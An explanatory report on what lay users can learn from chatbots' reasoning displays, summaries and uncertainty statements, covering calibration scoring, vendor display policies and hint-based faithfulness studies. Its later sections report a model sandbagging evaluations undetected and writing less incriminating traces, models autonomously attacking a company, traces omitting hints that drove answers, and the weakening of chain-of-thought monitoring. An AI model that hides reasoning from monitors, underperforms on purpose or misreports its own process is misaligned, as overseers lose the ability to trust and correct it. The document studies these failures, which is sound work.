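# What users can understand of a language model's displayed reasoning and stated limits

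## What users can see and what they can understand

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many now accompany their answers with an account of the reasoning, a remark that an answer may be uncertain, or a standing notice that the system makes mistakes. A person who asks about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease often cannot check the answer independently, so these disclosures may be the only clue to whether it deserves trust. Their usefulness to a reader without technical training depends partly on the software and partly on the reader.

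### How a model writes an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, describe the basic product of training as a general-purpose next-word predictor. Developers then adapt it by training it further on specialised data, using people's preferences among its outputs as a reward signal, or putting instructions into its input. A high probability for the next token does not mean that the finished sentence is likely to be true.

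Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a single rule:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}(S_k)$ is the token that the model produces from the sequence $S_k$, and $\oplus$ means "append". The software applies the rule over and over until the answer is complete. Between one application and the next, the text is all that carries over. (Models do keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time, but it holds nothing that they could not recompute from the tokens.)

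Each application of the rule can do only a limited amount of calculation, so it helps a model to write something before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this, and the text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model notes that the third side is missing, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root, 13, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, later applications of the rule can use it without recalculating it.

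The model uses the trace to carry information from one step to the next, and this affects how a reader should interpret it. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. That person would write down whatever the next interval needs. Several mental steps might go into a single word, and some abbreviations might make sense to nobody else.

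Their other illustration uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42. But someone who sees this list does not learn the rule, which is to multiply each number by the one in the same position in the reversed list, then add the products. Another program could store every number with ten added, writing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and work just as well.

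Both illustrations show that a text can be necessary to a computation without describing it. They do not show how often a trace in ordinary English differs from the calculation behind it. Levy and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments for their firmer conclusion that traces are not faithful explanations.

### What may be on the screen

A panel labeled "reasoning" may show the model's reasoning trace, but in many products it shows a reasoning summary, which another model usually writes from the trace. The model computes its answer partly from the trace, so a change in the trace can change the answer. The answer does not depend on the summary, so the summary can omit a mistake or hide a gap in the reasoning without affecting the answer.

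A post-hoc explanation comes later still, when the user asks how the model got its answer and the model generates new text in reply. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model drew partly on something like a lookup table for adding numbers of roughly those sizes, and partly on features that calculate sums. When they asked how the model had done this, its output described the schoolbook procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying. That procedure does give 95, but the explanation leaves out the lookup table.

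*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Training a text generator on human-written explanations favours output that resembles a human explanation, but does not guarantee that the output matches the model's computation.

Statements of limits are about how far to rely on the output, and they need not explain where it came from. Some apply to a single answer ("I'm not sure about the date") and can vary from answer to answer. A footer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is the same under every answer, so it can lower a reader's trust in all of them but cannot show which ones contain mistakes.

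### Showing steps and conveying meaning

This report uses two terms to distinguish what users see from what they understand. Procedural transparency means that the user sees steps by which the model produced an answer, or text that the product presents as those steps. Semantic transparency means that the user can understand what a disclosure means and what it implies about relying on the answer. This is a working distinction, not an established one.

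Liao and Vaughan note that researchers have no agreed definition of transparency, and Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same of the related terms "interpretability" and "explanation". Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for how institutions design, test and govern a system, and treats how a given output arose as a question of interpretability. Liao and Vaughan separate a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works. Their division sorts information by its subject, whereas the procedural and semantic distinction separates displaying information from making it understood.

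The triangle trace is procedurally transparent to anyone who sees it, but semantically transparent only to a reader who knows the theorem and has some idea whether tidy steps make a right answer more likely. The sentence "about one in three answers of this kind is wrong" contains no steps, but most adults could act on it.

The distinction has roots in two literatures. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the public, and a mismatch between the mathematical procedure and "human styles of semantic interpretation". *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) quotes the phrase and builds on it. The mismatch is the hardest of the three to remove. Even if a company published every number inside its model and taught every customer linear algebra, people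 would still be looking for reasons in a calculation that nobody organised around reasons. If the Catalan example is any guide, a reasoning trace can seem to remove the mismatch, because it is in English, without actually doing so.

Larsson and colleagues distinguish the explanation of an algorithm from its mediation, meaning the words, symbols and interfaces that convey it, and from the literacy of the person receiving it. They cite online privacy notices as a cautionary example. Cookie banners and consent agreements are partly meant to make data collection more transparent, but several studies indicate that most consumers do not understand such notices and that people disregard them because there are so many. Larsson and colleagues are also wary of teaching users more as a remedy, since this can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individuals.

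The term "semantic transparency" comes from the study of diagrams. In *The “Physics” of Notations* (2009), Moody defined it as the extent to which a person can infer a symbol's meaning from its appearance, and proposed a scale based on what a novice would infer. A stick figure for a person is "immediate" because a novice understands it without help. A plain rectangle is "opaque", the zero point of the scale, because its link to its meaning is arbitrary. Symbols between these two suggest their meaning but need some initial explanation. "Perverse" symbols fall below zero because a novice would probably infer the wrong meaning from them.

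*Visual Notation Design 2.0* (Caire, Genon and colleagues, 2013) used Moody's scale in an experiment on a diagram language for software planning, with 65 students who had never seen the language. Each student saw one of four sets of nine symbols and matched every symbol to one of nine definitions, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Students correctly matched 17% of the language's standard symbols, which experts had designed, 39% of a set that experts had redesigned on Moody's principles, and 67% of a set made up of the drawings other students had most often produced for the same concepts. Of the eighteen students who saw the standard "actor" symbol, two chose the right definition and seven chose the same wrong one.

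The groups were small, with 16 to 18 students per set, but the differences were large. Caire and colleagues also asked a panel of novices to pick the drawings that conveyed each concept best, and the chosen drawings scored only 42%. People's opinions about which drawings were clear did not reliably predict what they and their peers could read correctly. A company that asks users whether they find a reasoning display helpful has therefore not yet measured its semantic transparency.

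Researchers sometimes rely on their own judgement of what a novice would understand. In *A visual analysis of the process of process modeling*, Claes, Vanderfeesten and colleagues (2015) restate Moody's criterion as whether a novice could guess each symbol's meaning, then use their own expert judgement to apply it to a chart of coloured dots. They conclude that only a dot's horizontal position, which stands for time, would be clear to a novice.

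Applying the idea to chatbots rather than diagrams stretches it in two ways. First, the term originally described only the look of a symbol, not whether to rely on an answer. *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering* (Abbad-Andaloussi et al., 2026) still uses it in that sense, which comes from Moody. Second, a diagram symbol has an official meaning, so a tester can mark a guess right or wrong, but the word "probably" in a chatbot's reply has none. The tester has to supply one, and the natural choice is how often answers containing the word turn out to be right. Moody's negative range still applies very well to chatbots. A post-hoc account of carrying digits, which a reader takes as a record of what the model did, is perverse in Moody's sense because the reader understands every word and comes away with a false belief.

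### Truth, understanding and better decisions

Discussions of AI transparency often fail to distinguish whether a disclosure accurately describes the model, whether the reader understands it, and whether it improves what the reader does next.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure plausibility, however researchers word the question.

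Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into conditions. Each step must be causally relevant. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step fails this condition. The answer must also depend on the steps. Suppose a prompt about a triangle contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the line and conclude "32 cm" without mentioning the source, in which case the displayed derivation did not produce the answer. The trace must also be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause of the answer.

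Barez and colleagues add soundness, meaning correct reasoning, to the list, though they concede that a model can reason incorrectly. That makes soundness an odd addition. A faithful record of a bad argument would be very useful, because the user could see the mistake and reject the answer.

A trace can be faithful without reporting every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues ask only for a correct, simplified account of the causes that matter. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, and the degree may differ between tasks and even between single inputs. Researchers disagree about how to test for omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* treats a trace's failure to mention an influential hint in the prompt as evidence that the trace is unfaithful, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues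 that a trace can leave out the hint and still be faithful. Truth is a simpler matter for statements of limits. If a model says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be right.

Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones, even though every explanation is false. An experiment in which users do better with explanations than without them is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful.

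Whether that matters depends on the use. The fake highlighting is useful to someone who wants to know which trivia answers to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case the reasons have legal consequences, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

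A disclosure can also be easy to understand but too general to help. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is true, and nearly everyone understands it, but it doesn't help a user choose between two answers on the same screen.

### Measuring whether confidence helps

To find out whether a disclosure improves judgement, researchers need to score what users believe and what they do. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and a user can easily have it without calibration, or the reverse.

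If a chatbot gets six of ten answers right and a user is 85% confident in each answer, the user is overconfident by 25 percentage points, the difference between their average confidence and the share of right answers. The user also shows no discrimination, because right and wrong answers get the same 85%. This overconfidence differs from the "calibration gap" in experiments on expressed uncertainty, which compares users' confidence with the model's internal confidence.

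Now suppose a warning lowers the user's confidence in every answer to 60%. Calibration is then perfect, because 60% of the answers are right, but discrimination is still zero. The user can't tell which four answers are wrong any better than before.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, combines both properties in one number:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

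Here $N$ is the number of answers, $p_i$ is the user's confidence in answer $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the user is 85% confident in every answer, each right answer contributes $(0.85-1)^2 = 0.0225$ and each wrong one $(0.85-0)^2 = 0.7225$, for an average of 0.3025. If the user is 60% confident in every answer, the average is 0.24.

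For a user who gives every answer the same confidence $p$, when a share $a$ of the answers is right, the formula reduces to

$$BS = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term is the squared miscalibration, here $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and the warning removes all of it. The second term, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, does not contain $p$, so a uniform change in confidence cannot change it. A user can score below 0.24 only by starting to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

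The last two hypothetical users in the comparison see the same ten answers. Discrimination here is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones.

| User's confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% in all ten answers | 25 points | 0 points | 0.30 |
| 60% in all ten answers | 0 points | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 80% in five answers (four right), 40% in the other five (two right) | 0 points | 17 points | 0.20 |
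| 95% in the six right answers, 75% in the four wrong ones | 27 points | 20 points | 0.23 |

The user in the last row is the most overconfident of the four but still gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated user at 60%, so a single score may not show what kind of help a person needs. Another common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and the user in the last row scores a perfect 1.

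Confidence is a belief, and reliance is how the user acts on it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose all four users accept an answer only when they are at least 70% confident in it. The user at 85% accepts all ten answers, including the four wrong ones. The user at 60% rejects all ten, including the six right ones. The user who splits the answers between 80% and 40% accepts four right answers and one wrong one, and rejects two right answers and three wrong ones, so seven of the ten decisions are appropriate.

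The user who is 95% confident in right answers and 75% confident in wrong ones also accepts everything, and makes the same four errors as the user at 85%. But this user could get all ten decisions right by raising the threshold for accepting an answer to 80%. No threshold would achieve this for a user who is equally confident in every answer. An experiment that measured only overreliance would count the uniform drop from 85% to 60% as a complete success, because the number of wrong answers accepted falls from four to zero. However, the number of appropriate decisions also falls, from six to four.

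## How much of the reasoning deployed products show

In late 2026, users who open a reasoning panel usually see a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself. Some products show the summary, some fold it behind a button, and some leave it out. Companies make these choices separately for their consumer apps and for the API, the interface programmers use to send requests from their own software. The API's defaults also affect ordinary users, because other companies use it to run many of the chatbots on shopping, banking or health sites.

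### From trace to screen at Anthropic

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes these steps in unusual detail. The API returns each reply in blocks, with a thinking block before the answer. The thinking block has a field for readable text and a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full trace. The developer's software cannot read the signature, but can send it back with the next message so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. No setting makes the readable field show the raw trace.

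Developers use a setting called "display" to choose whether the readable field holds a summary ("summarized") or is empty ("omitted"). Anthropic made "omitted" the default on its newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2, while Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default. A firm that builds a chatbot on one of the newer models and doesn't change this setting therefore has no reasoning to show its customers.

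A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic states that summarization preserves the key ideas, but gives no figures on how often a summary drops one. Little seems to be missing from the summary in the guide's example, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions with their remainders and gives 21 as the answer, so a reader who can do long division could check every line. Longer traces leave more room for omissions. Anthropic bills for every token of the full trace, so a developer can tell from the bill that the trace and the summary differ in length.

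These blocks can contain progress updates as well as reasoning. When a recent Claude model uses tools, for instance to search or edit files, it can write an update between steps to tell the user what it has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the update reports that a login program never refreshes an expired token and that the model is about to edit the file. The API condenses these updates too, and under the "summarized" setting a developer cannot tell them from condensed reasoning. A user may therefore mistake an update the model wrote for readers for part of its reasoning.

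Asking the model directly for its reasoning may not help. Several recent Claude models come with classifiers, programs that screen requests and can decline them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists "reasoning_extraction" among the grounds for declining. Requests for the reasoning verbatim or in full typically trigger this, as do templates with a scratchpad section for the model to fill in before answering. Users can still request a brief explanation of an answer, the evidence for it or an overview of what the model did. A brief explanation is post-hoc and has the same weaknesses as the carried-digits account of 36 + 59. It is probably better to ask for evidence, since a reader can check a quoted lease clause without knowing how the model found it.

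The Claude app shows more than the API does by default. According to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a "Thinking" indicator with a timer runs while the model works, and an expandable "Thinking" section then appears above the response. Clicking on it opens a summary. Anthropic tells users that reviewing this text can help them verify how Claude arrived at its conclusion. That is generous, because the summary is a second model's account of the reasoning trace, and the trace itself may not record how Claude reached its answer.

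The reasoning shown in the app occasionally breaks off, with a message that the rest of the thought process is unavailable. This happens when Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning as potentially harmful. The break does not mean that the model stopped reasoning there or that its answer is wrong.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of the models it hosts. A single response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The API returns a summary of the reasoning only if the developer asks for one, and OpenAI may require the developer's organization to complete verification before it provides summaries for the latest models.

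OpenAI's documentation includes a sample reasoning summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The answer is one sentence, but the summary is a first-person paragraph in which the model calls the question straightforward, considers adding a hint of the city's charm and decides to be brief. Readers learn something about the tone of the reply but nothing about how the model came up with "Paris". The summary is procedurally transparent, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to believe the answer.

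ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer app, has shown varying amounts of its models' reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reported that in February 2025 OpenAI began showing free and paid users more of the model's steps, in response to pressure from rivals including the Chinese company DeepSeek. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency* (2025) reported that users noticed the new text still read like a summary, and that OpenAI acknowledged this. In August 2025, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explained that ChatGPT uses a summarizer model that also reviews the text and blocks harmful content. A gap in the displayed reasoning can therefore be deliberate.

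Different products can show very different summaries of the same model's reasoning. In the summer of 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, complained on the company's forum that the summaries had disappeared (*Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*). After a partial fix, the user sent the same puzzle to GPT-5.6 Luna through both Codex and the paid API, requesting detailed summaries each time. The puzzle was to find one counterfeit coin among twelve, and determine whether it is heavy or light, in three weighings on a balance.

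Codex returned only headings, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy". The headings the user listed don't include which coins go on the scale. The paid API returned whole paragraphs, but the paragraph the user quoted is mostly about how to word the answer, such as writing "left pan down" to avoid ambiguity. The model used 2,588 reasoning tokens on that run. One run through each product isn't enough to establish how their summaries usually differ, but these runs show that a reader can infer little about a model's reasoning from the length of the panel.

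An empty panel is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have reasoned without returning a summary. In another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf called missing summaries "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request gives the model tools. In 2026, JD42 reported a separate fault in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. A respondent reproduced it on three GPT-5 models, which returned no summary when the developer asked for the "concise" version.

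Google defines Gemini's thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Unless a developer turns them on, the API returns only the final output, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of Google's documentation. In the format described in Google's *Gemini thinking*, every thought step carries an encrypted signature, but the readable summary is optional. This is close to Anthropic's design, in which software always receives the encrypted reasoning but people may receive nothing they can read.

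### Models whose traces anyone can read

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it writes, including the whole trace. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. OpenAI has released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, with traces that it intends for analysis and safety research.

Open weights do not guarantee that the public can read a model's trace. OpenAI tells developers who build a chat product on gpt-oss not to show users the raw trace, because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead. A person who runs gpt-oss at home can read the full trace, but a customer of a company that uses the same model may see roughly what a ChatGPT user sees. Lay readers may benefit from open weights mostly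 indirectly, through researchers who can compare full traces with answers and publish what they find.

### Why companies withhold the trace

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the model's raw reasoning trace. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it argued that watching the model think makes answers easier to understand and check. It also warned that users might find the text impersonal or come across half-formed or wrong ideas that the model later dropped, and that attackers might study the trace to find ways around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, it suggested that a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be displayed might start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview, and the Claude 4 models returned summaries instead.

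Anthropic's announcement also raised the possible compromise of hiding the model's thinking by default but training the model to be truthful when asked about it. The current arrangement relies much more on a second model's summary, and the classifiers can block some of the questions that the model would have answered under this compromise.

The main reason Anthropic gives today for hiding reasoning traces is distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another. Traces are valuable for this because they contain worked steps as well as answers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale campaigns using thousands of fake accounts, and warns that a model trained this way can acquire capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also guards against distillation, in part by restricting the reuse of encrypted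 reasoning across users, organizations and model families. Traces can also contain private information, which encryption keeps hidden if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

A company that sells access to a model has a commercial interest in preventing copies. Either that interest or the safety argument would be enough to justify hiding the raw trace, so the published reasons don't show how much each one counts. Neither explains why the summary is also left out by default. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving it out is speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send any thinking text. Developers pay the same whether or not the summary is included.

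These are reasons to accept a loss of information, and the full trace could still be useful to the reader. The size of the loss depends on whether people judge answers better after reading a full trace than after reading a summary, and companies' display policies don't show whether they do.

### What users object to

The loudest complaints about hidden reasoning come from programmers who use these models for long tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, hides thinking by default. *always show thinking*, a page offering an unofficial modification that keeps the thinking panel open, reports 195 reactions to a request for Anthropic to change the default. Programmers who file such requests are hardly typical users, so the count doesn't show how many people without technical training would open the panel.

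Some objections concern the logs of a model's reasoning rather than what products display. In June 2026 a Claude Code user complained on Hacker News, in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, that customers cannot produce a log of the reasoning behind their own agent's actions, because the readable text is a summary. The user also found the documentation so indirect that a reader might miss this. Missing text can also mislead people who study the logs. In April 2026 bcherny, an Anthropic developer, replied to an analysis suggesting that Claude Code had begun to think less. The reply said one likely problem was that the stored transcripts lacked thinking text that the model had still produced. Users can restore the thinking summaries with a setting.

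Another programmer, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, described a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 had put a new feature in a separate, needlessly complicated module. When the team asked why, the model's explanation was that they could later deploy the module independently. Much more questioning revealed that a recent line in the project's instructions had led the model to treat the original module as old code that it must not extend. The programmer was sure that seeing the model's thinking would have exposed this at once.

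That is plausible, but it assumes that the trace mentioned the instruction. The team learned the second reason, like the first, from the model's own later account. The second was more useful because the team could look up the line in the instructions.

Other users distrust the summaries. On Google's developer forum, a participant in *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'* argued that summarizing changes the words, that outsiders can't tell whether the summary is correct, and that it would be better to remove the summary. The first two points are sound for any hosted model whose raw trace is unavailable. The conclusion is less convincing, because even an imperfect summary can show an assumption that the user knows is false.

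### Reasoning that is never written down

All of these policies assume there is a trace to show. Recurrent depth, which runs part of the network repeatedly before the model writes its next token, weakens that assumption. OpenAI used it in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Kahn (2026) explains how it differs from reasoning in a written trace in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*.

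In an ordinary model, each token passes once through a stack of layers, which are successive stages of calculation, before the model writes the next one. With recurrent depth, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times. If $h_0$ is the list of numbers that enters the block and $B$ is the calculation the block performs, then

$$h_{t+1} = B(h_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, T-1$$

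After $T$ passes, $h_T$ moves on to the rest of the network. The intermediate results $h_1$ to $h_{T-1}$ are lists of numbers that the model never turns into words. Researchers sometimes call them "neuralese". A company could not display them as text, and a summarizer that works from the written trace could not summarize them.

Ordinary models already calculate in their layers without writing anything down, which is one reason a trace was never a complete record. Looping lets a model do more of this work between one written token and the next, so it may need to write less. Looping is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less, and adds that hiding part of the reasoning can also make a model harder to distill.

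Researchers objected mainly because companies read traces to catch models misbehaving. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed to a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and investigators depended on the models' traces to work out what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first press report was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

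Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder even without such changes to the architecture, and promised more details of Astra's design later.

Astra still writes traces, and OpenAI monitors them. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that these traces are harder to monitor than those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in them and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI does not mention recurrent depth in the overview, so the reported decline is not evidence that looping makes traces harder to monitor. The decline also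 does not refute Pachocki, because a perfectly legible trace can still leave out what a monitor is looking for.

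## Whether the displayed reasoning is how the answer was reached

Nobody can yet read everything a large model calculates, so researchers can't compare a trace with the full computation. Most of them test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something in the prompt that affects the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### Planting a hint

The researcher first gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The same question then goes in again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would include it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace discloses the hint:

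$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer with the hint disclosed}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Runs in which the model sticks with B don't count, because the hint had no visible effect for the trace to report.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before companies trained models specifically to reason. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team gave one hint by reordering the options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

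Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in questions from the benchmarks MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace disclosed it 25% of the time, and that of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a longer trace is not a sign of fuller disclosure. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure rates a little, then stopped helping.

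Two models are a small sample, and Young extended the test to twelve open-weight ones. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Five of the hints were text:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation
- a tag in the prompt that looked like an answer key
- a note about what the automatic grader expected
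- an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access

The sixth put the target answer first, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main comparison. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces openly relied on the hint.

The table gives results for eight of the twelve models. Its last two columns come from a cruder search for telltale words such as "professor" or "grader", which Young ran separately on the trace and on the final answer.

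| Model | Trace openly relies on hint (judge) | Hint words in trace | Hint words in answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
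| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Model size explained almost none of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, or weights, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Traces openly relied on the grader note in 78% of the switches it caused and on the unauthorized answer in 79%, but on the professor's opinion in only 54% and on the model's supposed earlier answer in only 36%. The last two hints are the closest to ordinary conversation, where people often tell a chatbot what their doctor or a relative thinks, or remind it of what it wrote the day before. These results suggest that such remarks can change an answer without the trace making the influence clear.

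### How much the rates depend on the test

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 39% of cases in Anthropic's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit and therefore easier to mention, that the hosted model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge applied a broader definition of disclosure. Any of these could explain much of the difference, so these figures don't show that models became more likely to disclose hints between 2025 and 2026.

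Even for the same traces, measured faithfulness depends on how disclosure is defined. Young also scored the traces with a looser method, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. Overall faithfulness was 82.6% by this method, about 13 points higher than by the stricter judge. The gap was wider on the professor hint, at 97.3% against 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor, state an intention to solve the problem independently, and then reach the professor's answer. The looser method counts this as disclosure, but the stricter judge, which was instructed to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint, might not. Young had no human-labelled traces to check either method against.

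Even a perfect score would show only that the traces disclose the hint. Barez and colleagues point out that a trace can disclose the hint and still include other steps that had no effect on the answer, or omit causes that the researchers never thought to vary. A high disclosure rate is therefore weaker evidence that a trace shows how the answer was reached than a low rate is that it doesn't.

### What reaches the reader

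The last two columns of the table matter to anyone who reads only the answer. Averaged over the twelve models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, meaning that the models recognize the hint's influence and keep it out of their replies. The word counts can't establish that, because the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model chose. Whatever the cause, people who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

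Most users who open a reasoning panel see a summary, which could lose the hint in the same way. If the summarizing model adds nothing of its own, the chance that a reader learns of an influence is

$$P(\text{in summary}) = P(\text{in trace}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{in trace})$$

With Young's average of 70% for the first factor, a summarizer that kept half of the disclosures would leave the reader with 35%. Even one that kept them all would leave only 70%, because a summary can't be more complete than the trace behind it. Users of commercial chatbots would need to know the second factor, the share of disclosures that the summarizer keeps. Researchers could estimate it fairly easily with open-weight models by running the planted-hint test, passing each trace through a summarizer and counting the disclosures again. For now, a reader who finds no mention of an influence in a summary can't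 tell whether the trace omitted it or the summarizer dropped it.

### What a model reports about its own calculation

Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identified features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which ones influenced which others as the model reached an answer. In the paper's best-known example, the model added 36 and 59, then described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

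The model had in fact used two routes at once. One estimated the total, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60. The other found the exact last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total in the nineties, only 95 fits both results, so the model reaches the answer without carrying anything.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and learned to describe addition from different material. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry, but no description of the two routes, which no person designed. When asked how it added, the model gives the explanation it learned from that text, however it calculated the answer.

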